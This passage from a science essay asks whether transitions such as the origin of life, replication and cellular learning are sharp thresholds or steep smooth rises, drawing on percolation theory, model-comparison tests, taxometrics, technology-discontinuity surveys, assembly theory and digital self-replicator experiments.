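It can be very hard to prove which kind of transition a system has, even when its rules are simple. In one three-dimensional model, each point of an infinite grid is open or closed at random, and an infinite cluster of open points appears once the share of open points passes a critical value. Mathematicians expect this transition to be continuous, but Cerf's *θ(p_c, ℤ^d) = 0?* (August 2026) still described proving it as the field's main open question.

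### How sparse sampling fakes a jump

It is just as easy to see a threshold where there is none. Suppose that success at some task follows a logistic curve, a smooth S-shape, and climbs from 10 percent to 90 percent over a fivefold increase in the size of the system. If *x* is the size divided by the size at the curve's midpoint, then:

success = 1 / (1 + *x*^−2.73)

Suppose scores on a task rise steeply but smoothly with system size, and a researcher tests two systems, one on each side of the midpoint of the rise and equally far from it. The larger system is ten times the size of the smaller. The smaller scores about 4 percent and the larger about 96, so the ability seems to have switched on somewhere between them. Testing three more systems of intermediate sizes would show the scores rising gradually.

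| Size relative to the midpoint | Success on the smooth curve | Success with a step at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 4% | 4% |
| 0.56 | 17% | 4% |
| 1 | 50% | 4% or 96% |
| 1.78 | 83% | 96% |
| 3.16 | 96% | 96% |

The two original scores fit both curves equally well, so they don't change the odds of either. Only measurements between them can help tell the curves apart. Even there, a short test can fail to detect partial ability, because a system that succeeds 17 percent of the time will fail every question on a ten-question test about 15 percent of the time.

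### Six tests

Researchers have several ways to distinguish a sharp transition from a steep rise. Which result they should expect depends on the kind of transition.

| Test | First-order transition | Continuous phase transition | Steep smooth rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample more densely | A gap remains | The gap fills, leaving a kink | The gap fills, with no kink |
| Change the measure | The break usually stays in place | The break usually stays in place | The break may move or disappear |
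| Enlarge the system | The jump happens over a narrower range and keeps its height | The kink gets sharper | The curve keeps its width |
| Reverse the change | The system may switch back at a different value | It retraces its path | It retraces its path |
| Repeat under identical conditions | Outcomes near the threshold fall into two clusters | Outcomes spread widely around one value | Outcomes gather around one value |
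| Compare models, with a penalty for extra parameters | A step does best | A kinked line does best | A smooth curve does best |

Denser sampling can show that an apparent jump is gradual, but it can't rule out a smooth rise between the closest systems tested. If scores rise from 4 to 96 percent between two systems that differ in size by a tenth, the rise may still be smooth within that range. The result sets an upper limit on the width of the rise, which is enough to rule out gradual growth over a hundredfold range, whether or not the rise is smooth. Denser sampling also requires intermediate cases, which biologists can't study alive if the species are extinct.

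**Changing the measure** can reveal steady growth that a yes-or-no record hides. A child who grows five centimetres a year goes from "not allowed" to "allowed" on a fairground ride in a single day. All-or-nothing scoring can make steady progress on AI tests look just as sudden. Zhao's book on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), therefore separates apparent jumps caused by the measure from those caused by a new mechanism inside the system.

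A poor choice of measure can also hide a real threshold. The number of links in the random network, for example, rises steadily through the threshold at *c* = 1. Averages are especially likely to hide one. If a hundred children each learn to ride a bicycle in one afternoon, at ages between four and eight, the share who can ride rises smoothly over four years. Someone who saw only that graph would conclude that each child learned gradually. Researchers need to follow individuals to find out whether an ability appears suddenly.

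**Enlarging the system** matters because a finite system never has a perfectly sharp transition. At the threshold, the size of the largest cluster in a random network of *n* nodes is proportional to *n*^(2/3), so its share of the nodes is roughly 10 percent for a thousand nodes, 1 percent for a million and 0.1 percent for a billion. The smoothed region around *c* = 1 narrows as the network grows, whereas an ordinary logistic curve would stay as wide as before. Zhao defines a candidate for emergence as a quantity whose curve is smooth at every finite size but approaches a sharp one as the system grows.

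Explosive percolation showed physicists how misleading this test can be. In 2009 Dimitris Achlioptas, Raissa D'Souza and Joel Spencer changed the rule for building a random network. At each step they picked two possible links and added only the one that joined the smaller clusters, measured by the product of their sizes. This delayed the giant cluster, which then appeared so abruptly in simulations that they reported a jump.

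Da Costa, Dorogovtsev and colleagues (2010), in *"Explosive Percolation" Transition is Actually Continuous*, studied a version that favours small clusters even more strongly. Their simulation of two billion nodes showed only that any jump was smaller than 5 percent of the network. Solving a million equations for an infinite network lowered this limit to 0.5 percent, which still did not rule out a jump. They therefore relied on a mathematical argument that assumes a pattern in the cluster sizes, one their calculations had shown at the threshold. The argument implies that *S* starts from zero and grows in proportion to the distance past the threshold raised to a power of about 1/18. In a network of 10^18 nodes, one link past the threshold would bring *S* to about 0.1.

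*Continuity of the Explosive Percolation Transition* (2011) then found that the jump in the original kind of model vanishes as the network grows. *Explosive Percolation*, a 2014 review by Bastas, Giazitzidis and colleagues, accepts that conclusion for random networks of this type. The jump survives under other rules. *Some Applications of the Percolation Theory. Brief Review of the Century Beginning* (2017) describes a three-dimensional model in which the corresponding quantity jumps by about 0.415 even in the limit of infinite size.

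The difference between a true jump and a curve with an exponent of 1/18 hardly matters for the continuity claim, because both are far more abrupt than anything its supporters have in mind. Applying the test to minds at all is a bigger problem, because nobody can make a mouse's brain ten times larger while keeping everything else about it the same.

**Reversing the change** can reveal hysteresis, where a system switches at one value on the way up and at another on the way down. Very pure water can stay liquid well below 0°C as it cools, but once frozen it melts at 0°C. A smooth rise should not show hysteresis unless the system is slow to respond, so experimenters repeat the test more slowly to see whether the difference shrinks. But many processes can't be run backwards. Da Costa and colleagues note that in explosive percolation only adding links makes sense. Evolution and a child's growth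 can't be reversed either.

**Repeating the process** under identical conditions can produce two separate groups of outcomes with little between them, which suggests that the system has two stable states. But *The Nature of Explosive Percolation Phase Transition* (2010) examined how the size of the largest cluster varied between runs of explosive percolation, and concluded that the transition is continuous even though finite networks behave much as if it were first-order. Two groups are also weak evidence if the conditions were not identical. Weighing cats and lions together, for example, gives two groups of body weights without any sudden change in either animal.

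**Comparing models** puts the question in numbers. A more flexible curve always fits at least as well as a simpler one it includes, so statisticians charge a penalty for each adjustable number. A common version, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), is:

BIC = *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, *n* is the number of observations, and *L* is the probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the model. The model with the lowest score is preferred. A smooth S-shaped curve has one more adjustable number than a step. To match the step's score, it must therefore make the data ten times as probable as the step does with 100 observations, and a hundred times as probable with 10,000. If Levin's supporters used this method, it would favor their opponents' model whenever the two fit equally well.

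The comparison also ranks only the models included in it. An S-shaped curve can be made steep enough to match a step almost perfectly, so with no observations inside the rise, the penalty alone would determine the result.

### How often psychologists find categories

Psychologists have done a large count of the kind that could support a default. In the 1970s, the American psychologist Paul Meehl suspected that a person either had a vulnerability to schizophrenia or did not. He and his colleagues developed taxometric methods to look for such a hidden category, which they called a taxon.

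One of these methods is MAMBAC ("mean above minus below a cut"). Researchers rank people by one symptom, cut the ranking at every possible point, and compare the average level of a second symptom on the two sides. If there are two kinds of people, the difference is greatest where the cut best separates them, so a graph of the difference has a hump. *Minimization of Childhood Maltreatment Is Common and Consequential*, which used three of these methods, lists the other signs of a taxon: a peak in a graph of how strongly symptoms go together, and separate humps in the distribution of people's overall scores.

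For decades researchers mostly judged these graphs by eye. In 2007 John Ruscio and colleagues introduced a safeguard in which they simulated one dataset with a category and another with only a dimension, both matched to the real data, and measured which dataset's graph the real one resembled more. The resulting index runs from 0 to 1. Values above 0.55 favour a category, values below 0.45 favour a dimension, and values in between are ambiguous.

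*Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) collected 317 findings from 183 articles that used the index. Of these findings, 75.7 percent supported a dimension, 16.7 percent supported a category, and 7.6 percent were ambiguous. Among 185 findings from studies that did not use the index, 57.8 percent supported a category. The difference is largest for schizotypy, a set of traits related to schizophrenia and close to Meehl's original subject. There, 29 of 33 findings without the index supported a category, compared with only one of 11 with it.

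Haslam and colleagues name alcohol use disorder, intermittent explosive disorder, problem gambling, autism, suicide risk and pedophilia as the best psychological candidates for real categories, though most of the supporting findings have been repeated only once. They doubt that the method misses rare categories, because larger samples did not favour categories, and samples of patients, in which a disorder is common, gave nearly the same average as samples from the general public.

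The case for autism as a distinct category has since weakened. *Categories or dimensions?* (Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 85 analyses of autism, ADHD and language and reading disorders. Some studies recruited people with a diagnosis separately and then merged them with other participants. Where merging was evident or suspected, 20 of 31 analyses found a category, compared with 8 of 54 where it was unlikely. All the studies that treated autism as a single condition had at least some merging.

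To measure this effect, Toffalini and colleagues simulated a trait with no categories. In each of 1,000 runs, they combined 1,000 people drawn from the whole population with 1,000 from the top 1 percent. The index never fell below 0.80. BIC also favored two groups over one, typically by 549 points, when statisticians consider a margin of 10 very strong. When they drew all 2,000 people from the general population instead, BIC correctly favored one group, although the index stayed near the ambiguous middle of its range.

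Haslam and colleagues conclude that the absence of categories is "a reasonable default assumption" for personality and mental disorder. Unlike a pseudo-null, this default is supported by a count of findings. Excluding the ambiguous ones, 240 findings support a dimension and 53 support a category, a ratio of about 4.5 to 1.

Those odds shouldn't be used for the emergence of intelligence. The count is informative about how adults differ from each other, but much less so about how any of their abilities began. Taxometric studies compare people alive today, and nearly all of them have already been through whatever transitions made human minds possible. If language had appeared abruptly, verbal ability could still vary smoothly among people now. Two groups can also be distinct today after a gradual history if the intermediate forms died out, as happened with cats and lions.

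### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for sudden progress in 38 technological trends in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). It measured each advance in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been growing by two units a year. Five years later, a new invention takes it to 800. That is 100 years' worth of progress in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

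They found a discontinuity of more than ten years in 20 of the 38 trends. Twelve trends, or 32 percent, had at least one discontinuity of more than a century that also broke clearly with the earlier pattern. The most dramatic came with nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Other trends, including the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018, had no discontinuity of even ten years.

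The researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they describe their rate as a loose upper bound. The rate also depends on which curve is used as the baseline. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Grace (2020) calculates in *Discontinuous progress in history* that it was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of warships. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that allows for this.

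The same survey can support very different odds, depending on whether one counts trends or new data points. Of the 38 trends, 12 had a large, clear jump, which makes the odds a little over 2 to 1 against one. Only 1.4 percent of new data points were large, clear jumps, which makes the odds about 70 to 1 against. To end up favouring a threshold by 20 to 1, a researcher would need evidence of strength 43 with the first figure and about 1,400 with the second. It isn't obvious whether the origin of language, for example, resembles a whole trend or a single data point.

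AI Impacts measured how far an advance exceeded expectations, regardless of what it took to produce. The *Great Eastern* was enormous because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, chose to build it that way. A large cause had a large effect, so the ship doesn't qualify as a sharp transition. Similarly, the United States spent about 23 billion dollars, in 2018 money, on developing the atomic bomb. Natural selection cannot work toward a distant goal, so jumps that came from unusual ambition or spending have no clear counterpart in evolution.

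Some of the jumps did come from thresholds, and these are more relevant. Grace explains the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, this way. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but their speed didn't count towards the Atlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Once they could, the record rose to about four times the speed of the fastest liners. An atomic bomb depends on a different sort of threshold. The chain reaction dies out if each splitting atom sets off fewer than one other on average, just as the trail of links dies out in a random network when *c* is below 1. A biologist can look for either mechanism in a particular step of evolution by asking whether an existing ability made no difference until some separate requirement was met, or whether each new part made further parts more likely.

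## From chemistry to the first living things

An embryo is alive from the start, so evidence about the step from chemistry to life has to come from things that seem to lie between the two, and from models of how chemicals could begin to sustain or copy themselves.

### Degrees of life

In *Is Life Binary or Gradual?*, Malaterre (2024) contrasts the binary principle, that everything is either alive or not alive, with the gradual principle, that a thing may also be more or less alive. Malaterre favours the gradual principle.

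Most of his intermediate cases come from microbiology. Some giant viruses are bigger than the smallest bacteria and have more complex genomes, but they depend on a host because they can't make everything they need to replicate. Some bacteria that live inside other organisms' cells have lost so many genes that biologists doubt whether they still count as living things. Starting from nonliving molecules, chemists have made protocells, such as fatty bubbles that grow and divide, and small networks of molecules that amplify themselves.

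Malaterre places such entities on a scale from 0, for simple molecules like carbon dioxide, to 1, for a bacterium like *E. coli*. He scores each activity separately, because a giant virus and a stripped-down bacterium are good at different things. One activity is staying separate from the surroundings. A pore in a mineral does this badly, since it can't move and lets little in or out. A bubble of fatty acids does it better but is fragile, and the membrane of a modern bacterium scores 1. *Beyond categorical definitions of life* (Malaterre and Chartier, 2019) estimated such scores by text-mining more than 30,000 scientific articles, and viruses came out less alive than bacteria. The method measures what scientists write about each entity, so it may partly reproduce the intuitions it is supposed to check.

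A critic can object that a handful of intermediates leaves wide gaps, any of which could contain a threshold. Malaterre accepts this, but replies that biologists have filled such gaps before and may fill the next one too. The argument could continue forever, with one side proposing a threshold at a finer level of detail (he calls this granularity) and the other looking for a new intermediate there. He offers two ways to end it. First, the appropriate level of detail depends on the question, so a doctor and a protocell chemist can reasonably draw the line differently. Second, each new intermediate limits where a threshold could be. A threshold can no longer separate carbon dioxide from *E. coli* in one step, though it might still separate a dividing bubble from a stripped-down bacterium.

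Whether a change looks sharp also depends on which variables a researcher plots, a choice Malaterre calls perspective. If the intermediates between molecules and cells died out, a graph of everything that exists today, ordered by complexity, might show a wide gap between the two. Plotting the most lifelike thing on Earth at each date might instead show a gradual rise across that gap.

Malaterre's reply works against a jump but not against a kink, in which life would be absent until some chemical condition held and then increase by degrees. The largest cluster in a random network behaves this way. It can be of any size above the threshold, so a collection of networks would contain plenty of intermediate cases even though the threshold is exact. The microbes are also weak evidence about origins, because stripped-down bacteria descend from complete ones. They show that living things can lose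 functions gradually, but not how chemistry gained them. Protocells are more relevant, although chemists designed them and sometimes used ingredients from living organisms.

### The principle of continuity

Origin-of-life researchers have a principle of continuity, which requires chemistry to have become life through modest steps, each workable given what was already there. *Continuity and Discontinuity*, an essay from a Georgia Tech chemistry laboratory, uses this principle to argue against models in which chemistry produced RNA, a molecule that can carry genetic information, and RNA then abruptly started biological evolution. If the principle is right, there were once many systems with partial abilities. They would have had short molecular chains before long ones, catalysts that acted on many substances instead of one, and frequent copying errors.

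The essay also explains why some gradual changes look like jumps. The ability to digest milk as an adult spread through northern Europe over roughly 5,000 to 9,000 years, or 200 to 350 generations. This seems instantaneous on the timescale of human evolution, but the frequency of the gene variant responsible can't have risen by more than about half a percentage point per generation on average. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs struck suddenly, but mammals then diversified through the same mutation and selection as before.

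The asteroid example also shows where the principle is weakest. The essay counts the aftermath as continuous because the mechanism of evolution stayed the same, but that mechanism had to begin at the origin of life. Natural selection can't operate until something passes on its differences. The principle rules out a working genetic system that appears from nowhere, but it allows a series of small chemical steps that crosses a threshold. Researchers have proposed several places where that threshold might be.

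### Autocatalytic sets

A catalyst speeds up a chemical reaction without being used up. In an autocatalytic set, molecules catalyse one another's production, so the set can sustain itself even if no single molecule copies itself. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman argued that such sets become inevitable once a mixture of chemicals is diverse enough.

Hordijk, Steel and Kauffman (2012), in *The Structure of Autocatalytic Sets*, use a simple model of this idea. Molecules are strings of 0s and 1s, up to a maximum length *n*. A reaction joins two strings or cuts one in two, and each molecule has a small probability *p* of catalysing any given reaction. The shortest strings are food, which the environment supplies freely. A group of reactions is an autocatalytic set if it meets two conditions:

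- Molecules involved in the group catalyse every reaction in it.
- The group's own reactions can make all its ingredients and catalysts from food.

For example, suppose the strings 0, 1, 10 and 11 are food. The string 0 catalyses a reaction that joins 10 and 1 into 101. The string 101 catalyses two more reactions. One joins 11 and 10 into 1110, and the other joins 1110 and 0 into 11100. These three reactions can keep going on food alone.

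Kauffman originally kept *p* fixed and let the strings get longer. With strings of up to 10 units there are 16,388 joining reactions, and with strings of up to 20 there are about 38 million. A molecule that catalysed an average of one reaction in the smaller system would catalyse about 2,300 in the larger one, so such a network unsurprisingly becomes self-sustaining eventually. Lifson objected to this exponential increase in catalysis, according to *Origins of Life* (2017), a review of the physics of the problem.

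Later work made the idea plausible again. Hordijk and Steel found in simulations that the number of reactions each molecule catalyses only has to grow in proportion to *n*, and Mossel and Steel proved this in *Random autocatalytic networks*. For strings of up to 20 units, each molecule needs to catalyse only between one and two reactions, which is chemically realistic.

*Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) continues Kauffman's argument and calls the appearance of these sets a first-order phase transition, in which a giant self-sustaining network forms once catalysis is common enough. But the giant cluster in an ordinary random network grows continuously from zero, so that comparison supports an abrupt change in slope rather than a jump. Hordijk and colleagues measured the sets at the level of catalysis where about half of their random chemistries contained one. The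 sets covered about 15 percent of all reactions in small systems, but only 6 percent when chains could reach 16 units (*n* = 16). This decline also counts against a jump, because a first-order jump should stay the same size as the system grows. However, 16 units is still a short chain, and the decline could level off in larger systems.

Whether the change looks abrupt or gradual depends heavily on the measure. A chemistry either contains an autocatalytic set or doesn't, so by that measure the change is abrupt, but the size of the set can change by a single reaction. In the example above, the first reaction is an autocatalytic set by itself because its catalyst is food, and the set gains the other two reactions when 11 becomes available. Larger sets usually contain smaller ones that could have come first.

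Repeating the simulation doesn't settle the question either, because each chemistry was a different random network. Half of them had a set and half did not, but that isn't evidence that one network has two stable states. The model also ignores reaction rates, so a real network could meet both conditions and still run too slowly to survive.

### The assembly index

Assembly theory, which the chemist Leroy Cronin and the physicist Sara Walker helped develop, gives researchers a threshold to look for in a sample. An object's assembly index is the smallest number of joining steps needed to build it when anything already built can be reused. A chain of eight alternating red and blue beads can be built in three steps by joining two beads, then two pairs, then two chains of four. A chain of eight beads of different colours takes seven steps. For molecules, the building blocks are chemical bonds.

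Marshall, Mathis and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying molecules as biosignatures with assembly theory and mass spectrometry*, modelled how likely a random process would be to make a given molecule. At an assembly index between 15 and 20, the chance fell to about one in 10^23 (a teaspoon of water contains roughly 10^23 molecules). They estimated the index of real molecules by breaking them up and counting the different fragments. Their samples included bacteria, yeast, beer, whisky, granite, coal, a meteorite and mixtures from experiments on prebiotic chemistry. Only samples from living things scored above about 15. Some of the whisky and a sample of bay sediment scored below that, so a low score doesn't show that life was absent.

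Hazen, Burns and colleagues (2024), in *Molecular assembly indices of mineral heteropolyanions*, challenged the threshold of 15. They calculated indices as high as 21 for clusters of atoms that form in water without organisms and end up in rare minerals. They also noted that assembly theorists had published two ways of counting steps, which usually differ by one or two, so the threshold might belong at 13 or 14. Their figures for the amino acid tryptophan are 12 and 11, but *Challenge-Based Funding to Spark Origins Breakthroughs* (2025) gives it 14 and lists it among the most complex molecules known to form without life. Published values for this small molecule therefore differ by up to three steps, which is a large enough gap to matter for molecules near the threshold.

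In *Experimentally measured assembly indices are required to determine the threshold for life* (2024), Walker, Mathis and colleagues replied that the threshold of 15 applies only to organic molecules with covalent bonds, and that other materials should have other thresholds. They added that nobody had measured the index of the mineral clusters, and that no measured organic sample had broken the pattern. Hazen and colleagues argued in their *Reply to ‘Experimental measurement of assembly indices’* (2024) that the bonds in their clusters are largely covalent too, and that a threshold limited to organic chemistry can't be the only test for alien life, whose chemistry might be different. But they agreed that lifeless chemistry probably has a ceiling, which they put below 25 for their clusters.

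A space mission could use such a ceiling even if it doesn't mark a sharp transition in nature. *The Physics of Causation* (2026) predicts that the ceiling rises with the amount of material, from an index of about 20 for 10^23 molecules to 44 for a planet's worth and 71 for 10^80. These figures imply that each extra step makes a molecule about 13 times rarer at any scale. The decline is steep but smooth, and the ceiling is the point where too few copies remain for anyone to find. The random network's threshold, by contrast, stays at *c* = 1 however large the network gets. *Metrology of Complexity* (2026) expects a phase transition because assembly theory's overall measure of selection grows exponentially with the index, but an exponential curve has no jump or kink.

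The line also blurs when researchers change the measure. In *Molecular assembly as a universal biosignature measurable by mass spectrometry*, Rutter, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tried to translate the line into two older scores of molecular complexity. The older scores would have put between 17 and 32 percent of low-index molecules on the wrong side. One compound found in meteorites has an index of 6, yet on one of these scores it ranks with typical molecules of index 15. Rutter and colleagues conclude that the assembly index is the better measure. They may be right, but then the evidence for the line depends on a single measure.

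The biggest gap is that the samples come only from lifeless chemistry and from organisms with billions of years of evolution behind them, with none from the transition between the two. *Challenge-Based Funding to Spark Origins Breakthroughs* proposes an experiment that could help. Chemists would start with molecules containing one carbon atom each, let them react in a single pot without any organisms, and measure the highest index among the detectable products. A mixture that reached 16 or 18 would show that the present threshold is too low.

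### Self-replicating programs

The clearest candidate comes from a computer simulation. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a random string of 64 bytes. Their programming language has ten instructions, two of which copy a byte from one place to another. All other byte values do nothing when run. In each round, or epoch, the computer pairs programs at random, joins each pair end to end, runs the result and splits it again. Instructions and data share the same string, so a program can rewrite itself and its partner, but nothing in the simulation rewards copying.

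In 40 percent of 1,000 runs, self-replicating programs took over the soup within 16,000 epochs. The researchers detected takeovers by compressing the soup, because many copies of one program compress much better than random bytes. To test whether the replicators had been there from the start, they stopped 1,000 runs after 128 epochs and found takeovers in only three. When they planted one working replicator, it took over in 22 percent of runs in the same time. With random mutations switched off, replicators still took over in about half of the long runs. The researchers concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another.

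Members of the same team have since revised this in *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026). They built a detector that checks whether a program can keep copying itself for several generations beside random partners. The detector can find the first replicator before any takeover, which the compression test could not. They used it to compare the soup with independently generated random programs.

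| Source of the programs | Programs tested, on average, to find one replicator |
|---|---|
| Interacting soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Replicators appear faster in the soup than in uniform random sampling, but much more slowly than in random sampling with a better mix of bytes. A replicator can therefore arise without interaction, though it can't spread without it. In another test, when Knierim and colleagues stopped programs from building longer pieces out of pieces copied earlier, replicators still appeared but no longer took over.

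Whether a replicator arrives gradually is a separate question from whether it spreads gradually. The arrival is close to all-or-nothing. The detector scores each program from 0 to 64 by how many bytes survive the copying, and counts a score of 48 or more as replication. Lowering that cutoff to about 20 hardly changes the results, so programs with partial ability must be rare. However, the detector misses programs that copy themselves into the wrong position, and these might be the intermediates a gradualist would look for.

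A replicator spreads smoothly but fast. It takes over a soup of *n* programs in about log *n* steps, as expected from repeated doubling. Seventeen doublings turn one copy into 131,072, and a soup a thousand times larger needs only about ten more. In simple doubling, the climb from 10 to 90 percent of the soup takes the same time at any size, so the rise doesn't become more abrupt in larger soups, as expected if it is steep but smooth. There is still a threshold, as in a nuclear chain reaction. A program can spread only if it leaves, on average, more than one working copy before other programs overwrite it.

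Repeated runs also give two outcomes, a random soup or one full of copies. The best evidence that both are stable comes from SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction. Random soups in SUBLEQ stayed random through billions of executions, and the team never saw a replicator arise. The shortest replicator they could write by hand was 60 bytes long. But when they planted a replicator in a soup, its copies often took over the whole soup.

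This suggests that whether the origin is sharp depends on how long the simplest replicator has to be. In a version of Forth, another programming language, a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. Programs that copied whole strings then developed from the one-byte replicator, a progression much closer to what the principle of continuity predicts.

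The simulations also give their programs a lot of help. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) contrasts systems like these with older ones in which the replicator contains its own construction machinery. A program can copy a byte with one built-in instruction, but the first molecules had nothing comparable. They may have needed a long series of chemical improvements before copying was reliable enough for a replicator to cross the threshold of one surviving copy. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues have shown that replication can begin abruptly, but whether it did so on Earth depends on chemistry that their simulation leaves out.

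### What a sharp start to replication would mean for cognition

If replication did begin abruptly, that would not show that cognition did, even in Levin's broad sense. A simple replicator in the soup copies itself whatever its partner contains, so it doesn't need to perceive anything. Its arrival would start natural selection, which could then build perception and memory in small steps.

*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) describes a simulation in which random 32-byte programs evolved both self-replication and the ability to solve mathematical problems. Solutions to harder tasks built on solutions to simpler ones. The need to solve problems also sped up the evolution of compact, robust replicators. So a system can acquire replication abruptly and still get better at solving problems in stages.

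*Modeling a Cognitive Transition at the Origin of Cultural Evolution* (2020) applies the mathematics of these thresholds to minds, using autocatalytic sets to model a cognitive change in human ancestors about 1.7 million years ago. But a threshold in chemistry would not be evidence that this later change had one. At most, it would add one sharp case to a tally of sharp and gradual transitions, which could justify a default assumption.

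A sharp start to life would matter most to believers in strong life-mind continuity, who see mind as an enriched version of life's pattern. If that pattern began with the first replicator, then mind was entirely absent before then and had a fairly definite beginning, however gradually it grew afterwards. Levin can avoid this conclusion because he doesn't think cognition requires life, but he would then need evidence that chemical networks can learn without replicating.

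## Learning and goal-seeking in cells, embryos and hybrid organisms

The best evidence that chemical networks can learn comes from computer models of gene regulatory networks, in which a living cell's genes switch one another on and off through the proteins they make. The models leave out replication, so any learning in them doesn't depend on it. But evolution shaped the networks they describe, so the models are weaker evidence about chemistry before life.

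### Training a gene network

Biswas, Clawson and Levin (2022), in *Learning in Transcriptional Network Models*, trained 35 published models of biological pathways in roughly the way Ivan Pavlov trained his dogs. Pavlov sounded a signal whenever he fed a dog, until the signal alone made it salivate. In each model, the researchers chose one molecule to act as the food, another as the signal and a third as the response, salivation. They kept only the trios in which stimulating the "food" changed the response and stimulating the "signal" did not. Then they stimulated both together and checked whether the signal alone could now change the response. They also looked for four other kinds of memory, the simplest of which is a response that stays changed after one strong stimulus ends.

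All but four of the networks had some kind of memory. The researchers tried every way of assigning the three roles, so they had 6 chances to find a memory in a network of three molecules and 720 in a network of ten. Three of the four networks in which they found no memory had fewer than four molecules. Biswas and colleagues suspect that networks this small can't hold memories, or hardly ever do, but there were also very few chances to find one. The number of chances can't fully explain why memory was so common, because random networks did not show similar memory.

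Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin (2025), in *Associative conditioning in gene regulatory network models increases integrative causal emergence*, simulated 29 gene regulatory networks before, during and after training. They measured causal emergence, the degree to which a whole network exceeds the sum of its parts. Causal emergence rose with training, and the networks' responses fell into five patterns. The researchers interpret the rise as an agent becoming more real as it learns. This interpretation relies on the philosophical assumption that a more integrated network is more of an agent, which the simulation can't test.

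Biswas and colleagues suggest that self-sustaining feedback may explain the simplest memories, and compare it to a latch, an electronic circuit that stays on after a brief pulse. A small model shows how a latch could evolve. Suppose a protein boosts its own production and also breaks down at a steady rate. If *x* is the amount of protein and *a* is the strength of the boost, then:

rate of change of *x* = *ax*²/(1 + *x*²) − *x*

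When *a* is below 2, breakdown outpaces production at every level, so any dose of the protein eventually disappears. Above 2, the protein can sustain itself. At *a* = 2.5, if a dose lifts *x* above 0.5, *x* rises to 2 and stays there, while a smaller dose decays to zero. The cell then has a lasting record of whether it received a large dose.

Mutations could raise *a* by tiny amounts over many generations, and permanent memory would still begin at exactly 2. A gradualist could point out that memory gets longer by degrees before it becomes permanent. At *a* = 1.99, the trace of a large dose takes roughly 60 times the protein's average lifetime to fade, and at 1.9999 roughly 600 times. Random disturbances in a real cell would blur the threshold further. Whether the threshold or the gradual lengthening matters more depends on how long a memory the cell can use.

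### Learning in single cells

Experiments on living cells have mostly tested simpler kinds of learning. One is habituation, in which an organism gradually stops responding to a harmless stimulus. In 2016 Romain Boisseau, David Vogel and Audrey Dussutour demonstrated it in the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single giant cell with many nuclei. To reach food, the slime moulds had to cross a bridge containing quinine or caffeine, which they normally avoid. They crossed slowly at first, but within a week they were as fast as slime moulds on a clean bridge. After two days without the substance, they were slow again. Slime moulds used to quinine still hesitated at caffeine, so they had not lost their sensitivity to everything.

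*Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped cell that lives in ponds, contracts when something jolts it. If the jolts continue, the average rate of contraction in a group declines smoothly. Deepa Rajan, Wallace Marshall and colleagues followed individual cells in a 2023 experiment and found that each one switched in a single step from contracting often to contracting rarely. The average declined smoothly because the cells switched at different times. The result concerns how one cell learns, so it doesn't show whether this kind of learning, called habituation, evolved suddenly.

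Human cells outside the brain also respond to the timing of a stimulus. Students remember more when they spread out their revision than when they cram. Kukushkin, Carney and colleagues (2024), in *The massed-spaced learning effect in non-neural human cells*, found a similar pattern in cells in a dish. When neurons form long-term memories, a protein called CREB switches on certain genes. The researchers gave the cells an extra gene, also controlled by CREB, for an enzyme that produces light. The enzyme breaks down quickly, so its level shows how active the gene has been recently. They "trained" the cells with drugs that trigger some of the same chemical signals that serotonin triggers in sea slug neurons.

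Four three-minute pulses of the drugs, ten minutes apart, produced about 1.4 times as much enzyme as a single pulse after four hours, and 2.8 times as much after 24. Four pulses also deliver more of the drugs than one, so to isolate the effect of spacing, Kukushkin and colleagues compared them with one unbroken 12-minute pulse. The spaced pulses still had the larger effect. Blocking CREB, or a protein called ERK that helps activate it, also blocked the spacing effect.

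Of the two cell lines, the one from a kidney is the more convincing example of learning outside the nervous system, because the other came from a neuroblastoma, a cancer of immature nerve cells. *Humans, sea slugs, kidney cells*, an account of the study, concludes that there is "a deep continuity of learning across all cell types". The experiment supports continuity of mechanism, since the cells used some of the same machinery as neurons. It is less clear whether a kidney cell ever uses such a memory, because the researchers measured an enzyme they had added themselves.

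The mechanisms of learning can also be very simple. *Engineering Basal Cognition* describes designs for genetic circuits, made from well-understood parts, that would give the bacterium *E. coli* habituation, the spacing effect and sensitisation, in which the response grows with repetition. If such simple circuits are enough, evolution could have produced these kinds of learning early and more than once, without any leap.

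### How tissues correct their shape

Neurons send electrical signals through ion channels, pores that let charged atoms cross the cell's membrane. Many also have gap junctions, which pass signals directly into the next cell. Other cells in the body have these parts too. Levin told hbarjournal, in *A Cure For Mind-Blindness*, that the channels and junctions are active long before nerves appear, in the embryo and in evolution. His colleague Dany Adams recorded an "electric face" on frog embryos, a pattern of electrical activity that resembles the face the embryo will later grow.

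When a tadpole turns into a frog, its eyes, nostrils and mouth have to move to new positions. Levin's laboratory produced tadpoles with these organs in the wrong places, such as eyes on top of the head or a mouth off to one side. The organs took unusual routes, and the tadpoles became frogs with normal faces. If each organ had followed a fixed list of movements, the frogs' faces would have ended up just as scrambled as the tadpoles'.

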